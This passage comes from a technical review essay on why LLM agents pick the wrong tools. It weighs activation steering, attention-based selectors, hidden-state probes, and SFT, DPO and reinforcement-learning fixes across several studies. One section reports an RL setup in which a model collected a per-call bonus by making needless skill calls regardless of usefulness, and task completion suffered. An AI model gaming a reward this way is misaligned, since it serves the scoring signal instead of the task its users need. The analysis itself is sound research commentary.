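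A bigger problem is that the 198 failures come from scoring the candidate names one by one. When the same models wrote freely, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time, which leaves about 64 errors in 900 trials. So for at least 134 of the 198 failures, about two thirds, the model must have named the right tool when it wrote freely. In those cases the model does turn its information into the right choice, and the error comes from the scoring procedure.

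### Interventions that are told the answer

Attention patterns alone can't show what causes a model to pick a tool, so Chen also intervened on the models in the same 900 trials. One intervention adds 8 to the raw attention score of every token in the correct tool's definition, before the softmax turns the scores into weights. Another adds a vector to the hidden state to move it toward the correct tool, following a steering method from *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A simpler intervention leaves the activations unchanged and raises the output score of the correct tool's name.

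| Intervention | Failures recovered | Correct picks broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Attention bias on the correct definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Steering vector toward the correct tool | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| Higher output score for the correct name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Attention bias on the definition without its name | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |

Prompt edits such as listing the correct tool first corrected far fewer failures. Chen infers that the model has already processed the definition and that the error must occur in the readout.

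In all these interventions, the experimenter knows which tool is correct and pushes the model toward it. A high recovery rate therefore shows that the push is strong enough, but it is weak evidence of why the model was wrong. The attention bias adds 8 before a softmax, which multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by e⁸, or about 3,000. In a head where the correct definition had 5% of the attention, it now has more than 99%. A model that can attend to almost nothing except one tool will probably name it, whatever caused the original error. The same bias makes the model pick a distractor when applied to one. When Chen boosted each of the three leading candidates in turn and chose the one that came out most probable, accuracy fell by 32 points, because a wrong tool often came out more probable when boosted than the right one did.

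The comparison with prompt edits is also uneven, because moving a definition up the list gives the model no information about which tool is correct, while the steering vector and the attention bias act directly on its choice.

The two strongest interventions recovered largely the same failures, with an overlap of 0.87 (the number of failures both recovered divided by the number at least one recovered). Chen takes this as a sign that both act on a single bottleneck. The overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each intervention recovered 180 of the 198 failures. They therefore had to share at least 162, which gives an overlap of 0.82. If their successes were independent, the expected overlap would be about 0.83. The observed value corresponds to 167 shared failures, about three more than expected by chance.

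The attention bias has most of its effect in the late layers. Chen applied it to one quarter of the layers at a time, using synthetic tool lists and two models. Applying it only to the last quarter raised the share of correct picks from 81.7% to 99.2%, compared with 84.2% when it was applied to every layer. Applying it only to the first or second quarter lowered the probability of the correct tool. According to Chen, the late layers turn attention into a choice and need a large enough gap between the tools to do so. The bias widens a gap that already exists but is too small.

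Copying would produce the same pattern, because the late layers are close to the output and the boosted text includes the tool's name, which the model may repeat. Chen tested this by leaving the name out of the boost (last row of the table). The boost still recovered 43.9% of failures, so copying doesn't explain the whole effect. But it also turned so many correct picks into wrong ones that accuracy fell well below the starting point, which suggests that the name contributes a lot to the clean result.

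### A selector without an answer key

An agent in use doesn't know the correct tool in advance, so Chen built a selector that relies on attention instead. It scores every candidate name as before and measures the gap between the top two scores. If the gap is at least the model's median, the selector keeps the top candidate. Otherwise, it picks whichever of the top three has the definition that receives the most attention from the last token of the prompt.

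The selector raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%, correcting 128 wrong picks and making 21 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, and a model trained specifically for tool calling also improved. Setting the threshold on half of the items and testing on the other half gave an average gain of 12.1 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on fitting the threshold to the test items. On Seal-Tools, another set of tool-calling tasks, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 90.7%. The selector follows attention only in uncertain cases. In a test with near-synonymous tools, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 11.0 points, while following attention every time lowered it by 4.7.

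This supports the readout explanation better than the interventions do, because the selector doesn't receive the answer. Attention contains information about the correct tool that the name scores lack.

The baseline is again the problem, because even with the selector, the models name the right tool less often than they do when writing freely. A developer who never used the scoring procedure would therefore have no lost accuracy to recover. When applied to free writing, the attention bias of 8 was far too strong and reduced name accuracy to 20%. A bias of 2 corrected two thirds of the failures and broke 4% of the correct picks. Because correct picks are much more common than failures, accuracy rose only from about 93% to 94%, even though this version was given the correct answer.

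Neither way of giving the models the selector's choice clearly improved full-call accuracy. Making them begin their calls with it lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 38.9%. Even making them begin with the correct name gave only 40.9%, because this takes the models out of their usual calling format and they get more arguments wrong. Chen avoided this problem by putting the selector's choice in the prompt as a one-line hint and letting the model write the call normally. Full-call accuracy rose to 59.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, clearly improved, from 27.7% to 33.7%.

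The selector also failed in longer tasks. Chen tested it on airline customer-service episodes of three or four steps, with the correct earlier calls already filled in, and it lowered accuracy by 27 points. The attention bias still worked when it was given the correct tool, so attention still influenced the choice, but attention from the last token no longer reliably indicated which tool was correct.

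### Tool vectors

Wu and colleagues work with hidden states instead of attention. Their method requires two or three example requests per tool and no training. The prompt lists the tools, gives the request and opens the call, so that the next thing the model writes is a tool name. The researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and average the states for each tool:

$$\bar{h}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_t^{(j)}$$

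The average is the tool vector. To predict which tool a new request needs, they find the tool vector that points in the direction closest to that of the request's hidden state. To steer from tool a to tool b, they subtract one vector from the other and add a scaled copy of the difference to the hidden state before the model writes the name:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the vector for `get_weather` is (3, 1) and the vector for `search` is (1, 4). Subtracting the first from the second gives (-2, 3). A new weather request has the state (2.8, 1.2), which points in almost the same direction as the `get_weather` vector. Steering adds α times the difference to this state. With α at 0.7, the value used in the main experiment, the result is (1.4, 3.3), which is much closer in direction to the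 `search` vector.

With 15 tools, there are 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target tool. Across eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model call the target in 56–78% of pairs, on requests not used to build the vectors. Without steering, the models called the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs. Most of the misses occur because steering at the last layer changes only the first token of the tool's name, so it can't distinguish between the four `get` tools. Steering can therefore switch at most 165 pairs, and it switched at least 161 of them in each of the three best models.

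This is strong evidence that the hidden state controls the choice of tool and that a simple vector can change that choice, but it isn't direct evidence about errors. The unsteered models already called the requested tool in 80–100% of cases, so the experiment mostly turned correct calls into wrong ones. The readout explanation requires cases where the hidden state indicates the correct tool but the model calls another.

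Wu and colleagues' own comparisons give that idea little support. On BFCL, three instruction-tuned models wrote the correct tool name 90–95% of the time, while the closest tool vector was correct for only 53–74% of requests. On 20 airline tasks, replacing each model's call with the tool that its hidden state indicated changed the success rate by -30 to +5 points, depending on the model. The most favourable result comes from MetaTool, where each request has ten similar candidates. A classifier trained on the hidden states chose correctly 76% of the time for Gemma 3 4B and 79% for Llama 3.1 8B, both 4 points above the models' own answers. For Qwen 3 4B, the classifier did no better than the model.

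Even those 4 points may not show that the model had internally identified the correct tool. A request about rain contains words about weather, so any record of its topic will also indicate a weather tool. Wu and colleagues checked this with a small text encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a vector. They gave it only the request, without the tool list. It identified the correct tool on 81% of BFCL requests, more than the hidden states of the instruction-tuned models did. On MetaTool, a classifier trained on the encoder's output scored 74%, close to the scores for Gemma and Llama.

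Steering can't depend on topic alone, because it also works between some tools that share a topic. Among airline tools, it switched the model's choice in 52% of pairs on Gemma 3 4B and 44% on Qwen 3 4B. But it never switched between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. On a list of real web services, three from each of five fields, steering usually moved the call to the right field but reached the right service in only 23–37% of pairs. It never succeeded between two services from the same field. Distractors are often similar to the correct tool, as with `get_weather` and `get_forecast`, so steering is weakest where agents are likely to need it.

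The same study shows that part of the choice takes shape in the middle of the network, not only in the late layers. In the middle layers of all three models examined closely, the steering vector worked better than a vector that simply raised the score of the target's name. At the last layer, it did no better. The researchers then removed the part of the steering vector that pointed toward the name's output score. In the middle layers, 92–100% of the switches remained, while at the last layer almost none did. This result is compatible with Chen's finding, since late layers can finish a choice that earlier layers began, but it means that an error could also begin before the information reaches the readout.

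### Knowing that a tool is needed

The idea that models don't use what they know has more support for a different decision, whether to call a tool at all. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, count a model as needing a tool for a question if that model gets the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Four models then answered the same questions with a calculator or a search tool available. Depending on the model, they called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator without needing it on 38% of problems, while Llama-3.2-3B needed it and didn't call it on 39%.

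The researchers trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read hidden states. One predicts whether the model needs the tool, and the other predicts whether the model will call it. At the last token in the late layers, the two probes' directions are nearly at right angles, so the two signals have little connection. In most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model did the opposite. Using the need probe's prediction to force or block the token that opens a call cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches in arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4% on new problems. The smallest improvement was on factual questions with the same model, from 30.5% to 19.9%.

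A probe that predicts need doesn't prove that the model has recognised the need. The researchers train it on the right answers, so it can learn any feature of a question that correlates with difficulty, such as the number of digits. Cheng and colleagues note that need is easier to read in arithmetic, where difficulty is visible in the question, than in factual questions. The right angle between the probes is also less surprising given that, for Qwen3-8B in arithmetic, the correlation between needing and calling a tool works out at only about 0.2, and classifiers for two barely related labels tend to use different directions. Either way, the hidden states contain information that improves the decision.

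Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, reach a similar conclusion with six models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their arithmetic tasks range from 20 + 20 to calculations in the trillions, and their factual questions range from the capital of France to details of invented places. A probe on the hidden state before the model writes anything separated tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.89–0.96. It still scored between 0.83 and 0.96 within each of three difficulty levels, so it isn't merely detecting which tasks the designers made hard. By default, the models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

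Sun and colleagues turn the probe into a fix by starting the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and letting it continue. On average, this cut tool calls by 0.48 per task, or 38%, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut almost as many calls, 0.46 per task, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points because the models also skipped necessary calls. The opening sentence had only a partial effect on the Llama models, and the method controlled them fully only when it also fixed the format of the reply.

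Wang and colleagues describe the opposite failure, a "Lazy Agent" that rarely calls tools even though whether one is needed can be read almost perfectly from its middle layers. Their steering method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 score for tool use, which reflects both missed and unnecessary calls, from 0.18 to 0.50.

Some of the tendency to call tools comes from the prompt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared coding requests that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" one. The average difference in hidden states between the two kinds of request gave a vector that switched calling on or off in every new request of this type. In long customer-service conversations, the vector switched on 70.0% of missing calls but switched off only 36.7% of existing ones. When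 the researchers removed the prompt's instructions for formatting a call, the model almost stopped calling tools. When they kept only those instructions, it called tools nearly every time. Here the prompt makes calling the default, and activations that depend on the request can suppress it, so the listing and readout explanations describe two parts of one process.

A signal in the activations can predict an error, but changing that signal may not correct it. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* describes detectors that used between 1 and 16 of a model's internal units to predict unnecessary and missing calls. Randomly chosen sets of units predicted these errors almost as well, and changing the detectors' own units had no more effect than changing others. A separately built steering vector, applied only when a detector predicted an error, cut unnecessary calls from 13.1% to 2.6% of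 the cases in which no tool applied and raised correct tool use from 68.9% to 83.1% of the cases that required one.

A count of corrections also leaves out the correct decisions that steering breaks. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models among four actions: calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. On Phi-3.5-mini, steering corrected 107 errors and broke 52 correct decisions, a net gain of 55. Those 52 were more than half of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to, and another 46 errors became different errors. On Mistral-7B, the steering vector did worse than random vectors, and on Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the random vectors did at least as well as the steering vector. On Qwen3-8B, steering had a net gain of 38 and broke nothing, but simply shifting the output scores gained 35.

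All of this concerns whether to call a tool, which is a choice among the same two to four options in every prompt. Choosing which tool to call is harder to correct this way because the options change with every list and are often similar.

### What steering requires in use

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it has to run on every call. It also requires access to the model's internals, so developers who reach a commercial model through its provider's interface can't use it. The delay is small. Chen's selector makes each call take about 1.2 times as long, but it needs the attention weights, which vLLM, a widely used program for running models quickly, doesn't expose. Sun and colleagues' probe adds less than a millisecond and changes no activations, but it still has to read them.

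Steering still works after some changes of context. Wu and colleagues rebuilt their tool vectors from reworded requests with almost no loss. When they removed five tools from the list or added five new ones, the old vectors still switched 18 to 20 of 20 sampled pairs on two 4B models. With much longer lists of 150 tools, steering reached the exact target only 20–25% of the time on the three models tested. Vectors from one model family didn't work in another, so a developer who changes models may have to rebuild them.

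A learned edit can also make a model favor a particular name rather than apply the reason for choosing it. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse (2026)* tested edits meant to make a model apply a changed condition, such as a new permission, when choosing from a menu of candidates. The experimenters then kept the candidates' identifiers but swapped the facts behind them, so that a different candidate became correct. With one of the edits, correct choices fell from 37 to 30 out of 128, while choices of the identifier that had been correct in training rose from 6 to 33. Stating the new condition in the prompt produced 65 correct choices.

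The clearest example of a model failing to use information in its hidden states comes from before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 4B named the correct tool on only 3% of BFCL requests, although the correct tool could be identified from its hidden states on 75%. Supplying the opening of the call didn't fix this, so the format wasn't the only obstacle. The instruction-tuned version named the correct tool on 92% of requests, but the share identifiable from its hidden states barely changed, at 74%. Gemma's large improvement came from changing the weights. However, much of the base version's 75% may again reflect the topic of the request, and the base version of Qwen 3 4B already wrote calls well.

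## The view that training creates the preference and must change it

Instruction tuning taught Gemma 3 4B to name the right tool, so training can change tool selection. According to the training explanation, earlier training also created the wrong preferences, and more training is the way to remove them. The second claim could be true without the first. For example, further training might teach a model to disregard praise in tool descriptions, which would correct an error that came from the listing rather than from earlier training.

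### Exposure to a single tool

Blankenstein and colleagues tested the first claim by trying to train a preference into a model. They continued the pre-training of Qwen3-8B (the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text) on about 3.5 million tokens about one tool that identifies the language of a text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the blog notes, how-to guides, troubleshooting checklists and other documents, each about 1,200 words long, which frequently mentioned the tool's name and description. The researchers then offered the model the same five interchangeable tools as before, with the same prompts and settings.

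The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of training, was still 12.2% after two thirds, and ended at 12.8%. Only the weights had changed, so training must have caused the rise. Training on prose about a tool is apparently enough to make a model call it more often.

The early plateau is harder to explain. After training on millions of tokens promoting the tool, the model still chose it less often than the 20% that an even split among five tools would give, although its odds of selection had grown about 23-fold. Some of that rise may also have been unrelated to the content of the documents. Any further training might disturb a model's existing preferences, and a tool that starts at 0.6% has almost no room to fall. A comparison model trained on unrelated text would show how much of the rise came from this effect.

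It's also unclear how much of the bias in ordinary models comes from exposure. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B mostly favour the same tools. They could have learned from similar text, or they could be responding in the same way to the same descriptions. If exposure were the main cause, I would expect models to choose older tools more often, since those have had longer to appear in training data. But the correlation between a tool's age and its share of the calls was slightly negative for all three models analysed, from -0.14 to -0.20. These values are indistinguishable from zero, and age is a crude measure of exposure, but they don't support exposure as the main cause.

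Another hint comes from a mishap in the same study. DeepSeek's early results varied between runs in some groups of tools. The provider had silently updated the model between runs, and the variation disappeared when the researchers repeated everything on one version. The prompts were identical, so the update had probably changed which tools the model preferred. Nobody outside the company knows which part of the update was responsible. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that preference tuning on human ratings may reward certain styles of writing and so favour tools whose descriptions use them, but they didn't test this. They also didn't try to remove the preference they had planted, which would have tested the second claim as well.

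### What the training loss rewards

SFT, the usual way to teach tool calls, minimises the negative log-probability of the correct call. Because probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of that call lowers the total probability of the others. If SFT could adjust each tool's score freely in the Paris example, its first step would raise the score of `get_forecast` in proportion to 0.61, the gap between its probability and 1, and lower the scores of `get_weather` and `get_stock_price` in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.58 and 0.03. It would therefore lower the strongest rival's score the most, without any training example of that mistake. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) starts from the common objection that a model shown only correct calls never learns what is wrong with its own habitual mistake, but the paper's own mathematics weakens that objection.

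DPO makes the comparison explicit. Its loss for one pair of outputs is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ is the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before the preference training began. The first logarithm is the current margin between the two outputs, and the second is the margin at the start, so the square bracket contains the improvement. The constant β scales the improvement, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1. If the outputs are bare tool names and the rejected one is the strongest rival, the current margin is the selection margin.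 If the outputs are full calls, the current margin also includes the probabilities of the arguments.

Suppose a model favours `get_weather` over the correct tool, `get_forecast`, by 0.7, and β is 0.5. Before training, the two margins are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is -log 0.5 = 0.693. Training then cuts the gap to 0.1. The margin has improved by 0.6, so the loss falls by a fifth, to -log σ(0.3) = 0.554. But `get_weather` is still ahead, so an agent that uses greedy decoding still calls the wrong tool. An agent that samples would benefit, because the correct tool's share of the two tools' combined probability has risen from 33% to 48%.

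The further behind the correct tool starts, the lower the loss must fall before that tool draws level with the wrong one. The loss must reach 0.668 for a deficit of 0.1, 0.533 for 0.7 and 0.201 for 3. An average loss over thousands of pairs therefore can't show how many wrong picks training has corrected. The loss also depends only on improvement, so at the start of training a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 gets the same push as one that it ranks wrongly by 2, even though only the second needs correcting.

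How far the margins can move depends on β. Once a pair's margin has improved by 6, the push on that pair has fallen to about a tenth of its initial strength with β at 0.5, but only to 71% with β at 0.1. A small β is therefore better for overturning a strong preference, but it also lets the model drift further from the frozen copy.

Training can even reverse the order of a pair without making the model choose the correct tool, because the loss compares only the two outputs in the pair. Suppose the log-probabilities are -1.3 for the correct tool and -0.6 for the wrong one, which gives them probabilities of 27% and 55%. Training changes the log-probabilities to -1.9 and -2.0. The correct tool is now ahead of the wrong one and the loss has fallen to 0.513, but the two tools have probabilities of only 15% and 14%. The other 71% has gone to other outputs, perhaps a third tool or a malformed call.

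Chen and Yuille guard against this by training the model on correct calls (SFT) before the preference stage (DPO), and by adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss during that stage. They tested both measures on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. Without the initial SFT, two small models scored 0% because a parser couldn't read any of their calls. Without the added SFT loss, Qwen3.5-2B scored 72.5% instead of 90.9%, and Gemma 3 4B scored 62.5% instead of 76.5%.

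SFT, which imitates correct calls, and DPO, which compares them with rejected calls, can also have similar effects. Chen and Yuille prove that if the rejected calls are random samples from the model, DPO's first step changes the scores in the same direction as SFT's, though the proof treats each call as a single option with its own score. In their method, the rejected call is instead a likely mistake that the model has just produced, so DPO lowers the score of that wrong call alone.

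### Where the pairs come from

DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the preferred output from the rejected one. If the two differ in tool, length, wording and final answer, the model can lower the loss by learning any of these differences. Most of the work in preference training for tools is finding pairs that differ in the right way.

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, show that training a model on its own tool use does not always improve its answers. They had Llama 3 8B generate training data with a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. When the model answered a question correctly with access to the tools and wrongly without them, they paired the two answers. Each side of a pair was the whole conversation after the question in one version and a single reply in another. They also tried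 SFT on the model's own correct answers. Self-training raised performance by 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, but had mixed results on two other sets of factual questions and on school arithmetic.

The choice of training pairs may be partly to blame. Before any training, access to tools slightly lowered the 8B model's accuracy when it reasoned step by step, from 77.9% to 75.8% on trivia and from 66.9% to 64.2% on arithmetic, so tools hurt on more questions than they helped. But the pairs were drawn only from questions on which tools had helped. The preferred answer was therefore always the one with tools, and no pair could teach the model when to do without them. Comparing whole conversations is a further drawback, because the tool call may be a small part of the difference between them.

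In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) build pairs that can favor either using a skill or skipping it. A "skill" is a stored procedure with a name and a short description that an agent can call. For example, `heat_object` tells an agent in a simulated household how to heat something. Giving the agents skills made no difference in 78% of 513 paired runs, helped in 13.5% and did harm in 8.4%. The harmful calls looked about as relevant to the task as the helpful ones.

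To find out when a skill helps, the researchers pick points at which the model is unsure what to write next. From each point they force one continuation that uses the skill and one that skips it, and let both run to the end of the task. If only one succeeds, the researchers mark it as preferred. If both succeed, they prefer the shorter one, and if both fail, they discard the pair. The preferred continuation used the skill in only 24% of the remaining pairs. The loss covers only the model's next three turns after each point, so training concentrates on the decision and its immediate consequences.

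On ALFWorld, a household simulation, Qwen3-8B completed 75.8% of tasks when it had access to skills but no training in using them. After DPO on pairs of whole episodes, one successful and one failed, it completed 75.0%. Adding the forks raised this to 82.8%, and two more rounds with fresh pairs raised it to 86.7%. The reported success rates are all multiples of 1/128, so the test probably had 128 tasks. The first round's gain would then be nine tasks over the untrained model with skills, and five over the same model without skills, which scored 78.9%. Much of what the model learned was to use skills less often, since its skill calls fell from 2.55 to 0.66 per task. But that can't explain all of the benefit of training, because in a second experiment, on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, skill calls rose from 0.73 to 1.01 per task and success still improved from 18.5% to 24.2%.

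Training on whole-episode pairs sometimes helps. Chen and Yuille tested ETO, an earlier method of this kind, on simulated customer service for a shop. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 20.4% after SFT to 32.6%. But the 9B model averaged 20.9% with ETO, slightly below SFT, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three training runs. Some instability is to be expected, because comparing whole episodes doesn't show which of many steps made the difference.

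Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DAVINCI-TOOL*, also branch from a shared point, but they let the model propose the alternatives. They stop an attempt at a decision, sample several different next steps from the model, and restore the simulated environment to the same state before trying each one. The model then finishes the task with greedy decoding, and a program checks the outcome. They pair a step that led to success with one that led to failure, and compute the loss only on the turn where the two differ. This gave 1,150 pairs. Each label depends on a single continuation, so a sound choice can be labeled as rejected because of a later, unrelated mistake.

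Chen and Yuille build preference pairs from an expert's recorded solutions, without running the task. At each step, they sample four actions from the model, drop any that match the expert's, and use the most probable of the rest as the rejected call. This takes little compute and targets the mistakes the model is most likely to make. Sampling more than four actions brought little further benefit. However, the method counts a call as wrong whenever it differs from the expert's. If two tools on the list are interchangeable, training on such a pair will teach the model to prefer the one the expert chose, which adds a bias without correcting an error.

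The two calls in each pair differ least in *TTPA* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o and its smaller version make a series of tool calls, write an answer from the results, and then write a question to fit the answer, so every question has a solution. Qwen2.5-7B then attempts the questions. Wherever its leading candidates for the next token have nearly equal probabilities, the researchers also follow the alternatives, which gives them several versions of the same call. A scoring rule deducts points for each kind of error, most heavily for a wrong tool name or a missing required argument. The method produced 8,550 pairs for 114 tools.

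In the worked example, the correct first step is to call `search_hotel_location` with "Malaga, Spain", which scores 1. The same call with "New York" scores 0.9, a call to `search_hotel` scores 0.18, and a call missing its closing brace scores 0. Training on pairs like these teaches a model to write valid calls with the right names. It may teach less about choosing between two real tools, because changing one uncertain token often produces the name of a tool that doesn't exist.

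The results fit that suspicion. On held-out questions made in the same way, with the same 114 tools, the share of correct tool names rose from 29.1% to 57.8%. On BFCL items that offered one function, full-call accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.5% on the user-contributed set and hardly changed on the other. On items where the model had to choose among several functions, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.7% on the user-contributed set and from 94.0% to 93.0% on the other. These drops are too small to mean much, and BFCL sometimes rejects valid arguments. In one case, the trained model named the right function for finding supermarkets but was marked wrong for setting an optional search radius to 5. Still, training nearly doubled name accuracy on familiar tools without visibly improving the model's choices among unfamiliar ones.

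In *RaTA-Tool*, Mattioli, Turri and colleagues (2026) train the choice of tool indirectly. Their tools are 920 AI models from the public library Hugging Face. A language model reads a request, which may include an image or a sound, and writes a short description of the input, process and output the task needs. A search program then picks the tool whose description is most similar. To build a training pair, the researchers generate five descriptions of the same request, prefer the one that leads the search program to rank the correct tool highest, and reject one of the other four at random.

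This recipe lets in some uninformative pairs. The researchers drop a request only if all five descriptions give the correct tool the same rank. If four put it first and one puts it fifth, the rejected description will usually be as good as the preferred one. The preferred description may also still retrieve the wrong tool, for instance if it moves the correct one from eighth place to fourth. The model would then learn a real but insufficient improvement, much as in the worked example above. The final set had 2,981 training pairs.

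### How much the preference stage adds

Headline gains from these methods usually combine two stages, SFT followed by DPO, which the table separates. The middle column for Chen and Yuille gives results after SFT on data that show each call under varying tool names and formats, because their preference stage uses the same variations.

| Study and test | Untrained | After SFT | After preference training |
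|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, customer service | 52.4% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, BFCL multi-turn | 30.4% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, MCP-Atlas | 16.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% |
| Mattioli and colleagues, 3B model | 28.2% | 68.3% | 68.8% |
| Mattioli and colleagues, 7B model | 28.4% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| Chen and Yuille, StableToolBench, 2B model | 45.2% | 83.4% | 90.9% |
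| Chen and Yuille, StableToolBench, 9B model | 65.2% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| Chen and Yuille, shop customer service, 9B model | 16.5% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

In the first five rows, SFT accounts for more than nine tenths of the improvement. Some of the gains from preference training are tiny in absolute terms. Yuan and colleagues used 89 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test with tools from many different services, so 3.4 points are three tasks. For Mattioli and colleagues, half a point is about 22 of 4,343 requests. Some scores also fell even though the average rose. In the BFCL tasks, preference training raised the score by 8 points when the user had left out a necessary argument but lowered it by 1.5 when a necessary function was missing from the list. The missing-function tasks are closer to tool selection.

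The comparison is a little unfair to DPO, which is applied after SFT has already fixed the easy errors. Yuan and colleagues also used 1,150 preference pairs for DPO, compared with 30,395 demonstrations for SFT. To show that training on preference pairs itself helps, a study would have to spend the same effort on more demonstrations and see whether they improved the model as much.

The gain from each addition also depends on which comes first. On StableToolBench, Chen and Yuille's 2B model scored 57.1% after plain SFT. Preference training without varied names and formats raised this to 88.0%, a gain of 31 points. SFT with the variations reached 83.4%, and adding the full preference method raised that by only 7.5 points. The two improvements evidently correct many of the same errors.

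In the table, preference training adds the most where SFT helped least. On the long shop conversations, SFT improved the 9B model by only 7 points, and preference training then added almost 18. One possible reason is that a long conversation gives the model many chances to go wrong, and demonstrations of perfect service give it little practice at avoiding the mistakes it tends to make. The result is an average of three training runs with standard deviations of about 4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

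Huang and colleagues compare their model only with the untrained one and with other companies' models, so their results cannot rule out that plain imitation of the preferred calls would have done as well. Almost all of these scores also measure whole tasks or full calls, not tool choice alone. Chen and colleagues classified the BFCL failures that remained after their training and attributed only 7.2% to a wrong choice of skill or function, 40.3% to missing knowledge of the environment and 52.5% to later errors of reasoning. A model could therefore improve greatly on such a test with hardly any change in which tools it picks.

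### Rewards instead of pairs

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, not pairs or demonstrations. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model attempts each task several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 for calling `get_forecast` and 0 for any other tool. If two of four attempts earn the reward, the average is 0.5, so training makes those two calls more probable and the other two less probable. If all four attempts get the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that task.

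This makes RL poor at correcting confident mistakes. When the correct tool has a 39% probability, as in the Paris example, all four attempts in a group succeed or all four fail only 16% of the time. At 3%, this happens 89% of the time, almost always because all four are wrong. Chen and Yuille's pairs avoid this problem because an expert supplies the preferred call, so the model never has to find it by chance. The pairs of Yuan and colleagues still have it, since both sides come from the model's own attempts.

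Chen and Yuille compared GRPO with their own method on the same models. On StableToolBench, GRPO reached between 85.0% and 88.6%, depending on model size, and their method between 90.9% and 94.1%. They report that on many steps all four of GRPO's attempts received the same score. In the shop conversations, the 9B model reached 40.0% with GRPO and 41.4% with preference pairs, which is no real difference given the spread between runs. A GRPO training step there took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step because the model had to hold new conversations, whereas a step of preference training took 1.6 times as long.

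RL has an advantage that these scores don't capture. Pairs built on an expert's solution cover only the situations the expert got into. A model that makes an early mistake ends up in situations no expert reached, and only training on its own attempts gives it practice there.

What RL teaches also depends on what the reward is for. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the household tasks with 10 points for completing a task, a deduction of 0.1 for an invalid action and a bonus of 1 for every skill call that ran without an error. The model got this bonus whether or not the call helped, and ten such calls added as much reward as completing the task. The number of skill calls per task went from 11.1 at the start to 1.3, then to 12.3 and then to 1.0, and did not settle over 40 training steps. By the end, the model completed 59.3% of the tasks, compared with 79.7% for a model trained without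 skills, although the model with skills had been well ahead at step 25.

Rewarding only the final result would remove the incentive to make needless calls, but it wouldn't identify them. In one household task, the agent had to put a tomato on a microwave. It called `heat_object` needlessly, put the tomato down, tried the skill twice more without holding anything, picked the tomato up again and finished in 18 steps instead of about 6. Because the attempt succeeded, rewarding success makes every step more probable, including the three or four pointless skill calls. Training on forked pairs handles this better because it favors the shorter of two successful continuations.

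### Hiding and changing names in training

All of these methods can teach a model to recognise particular names instead of reading the definitions. Function masking, used to train the Hammer models for function calling, counters this by hiding function names in the training data, so the model has to rely on the functions' descriptions.

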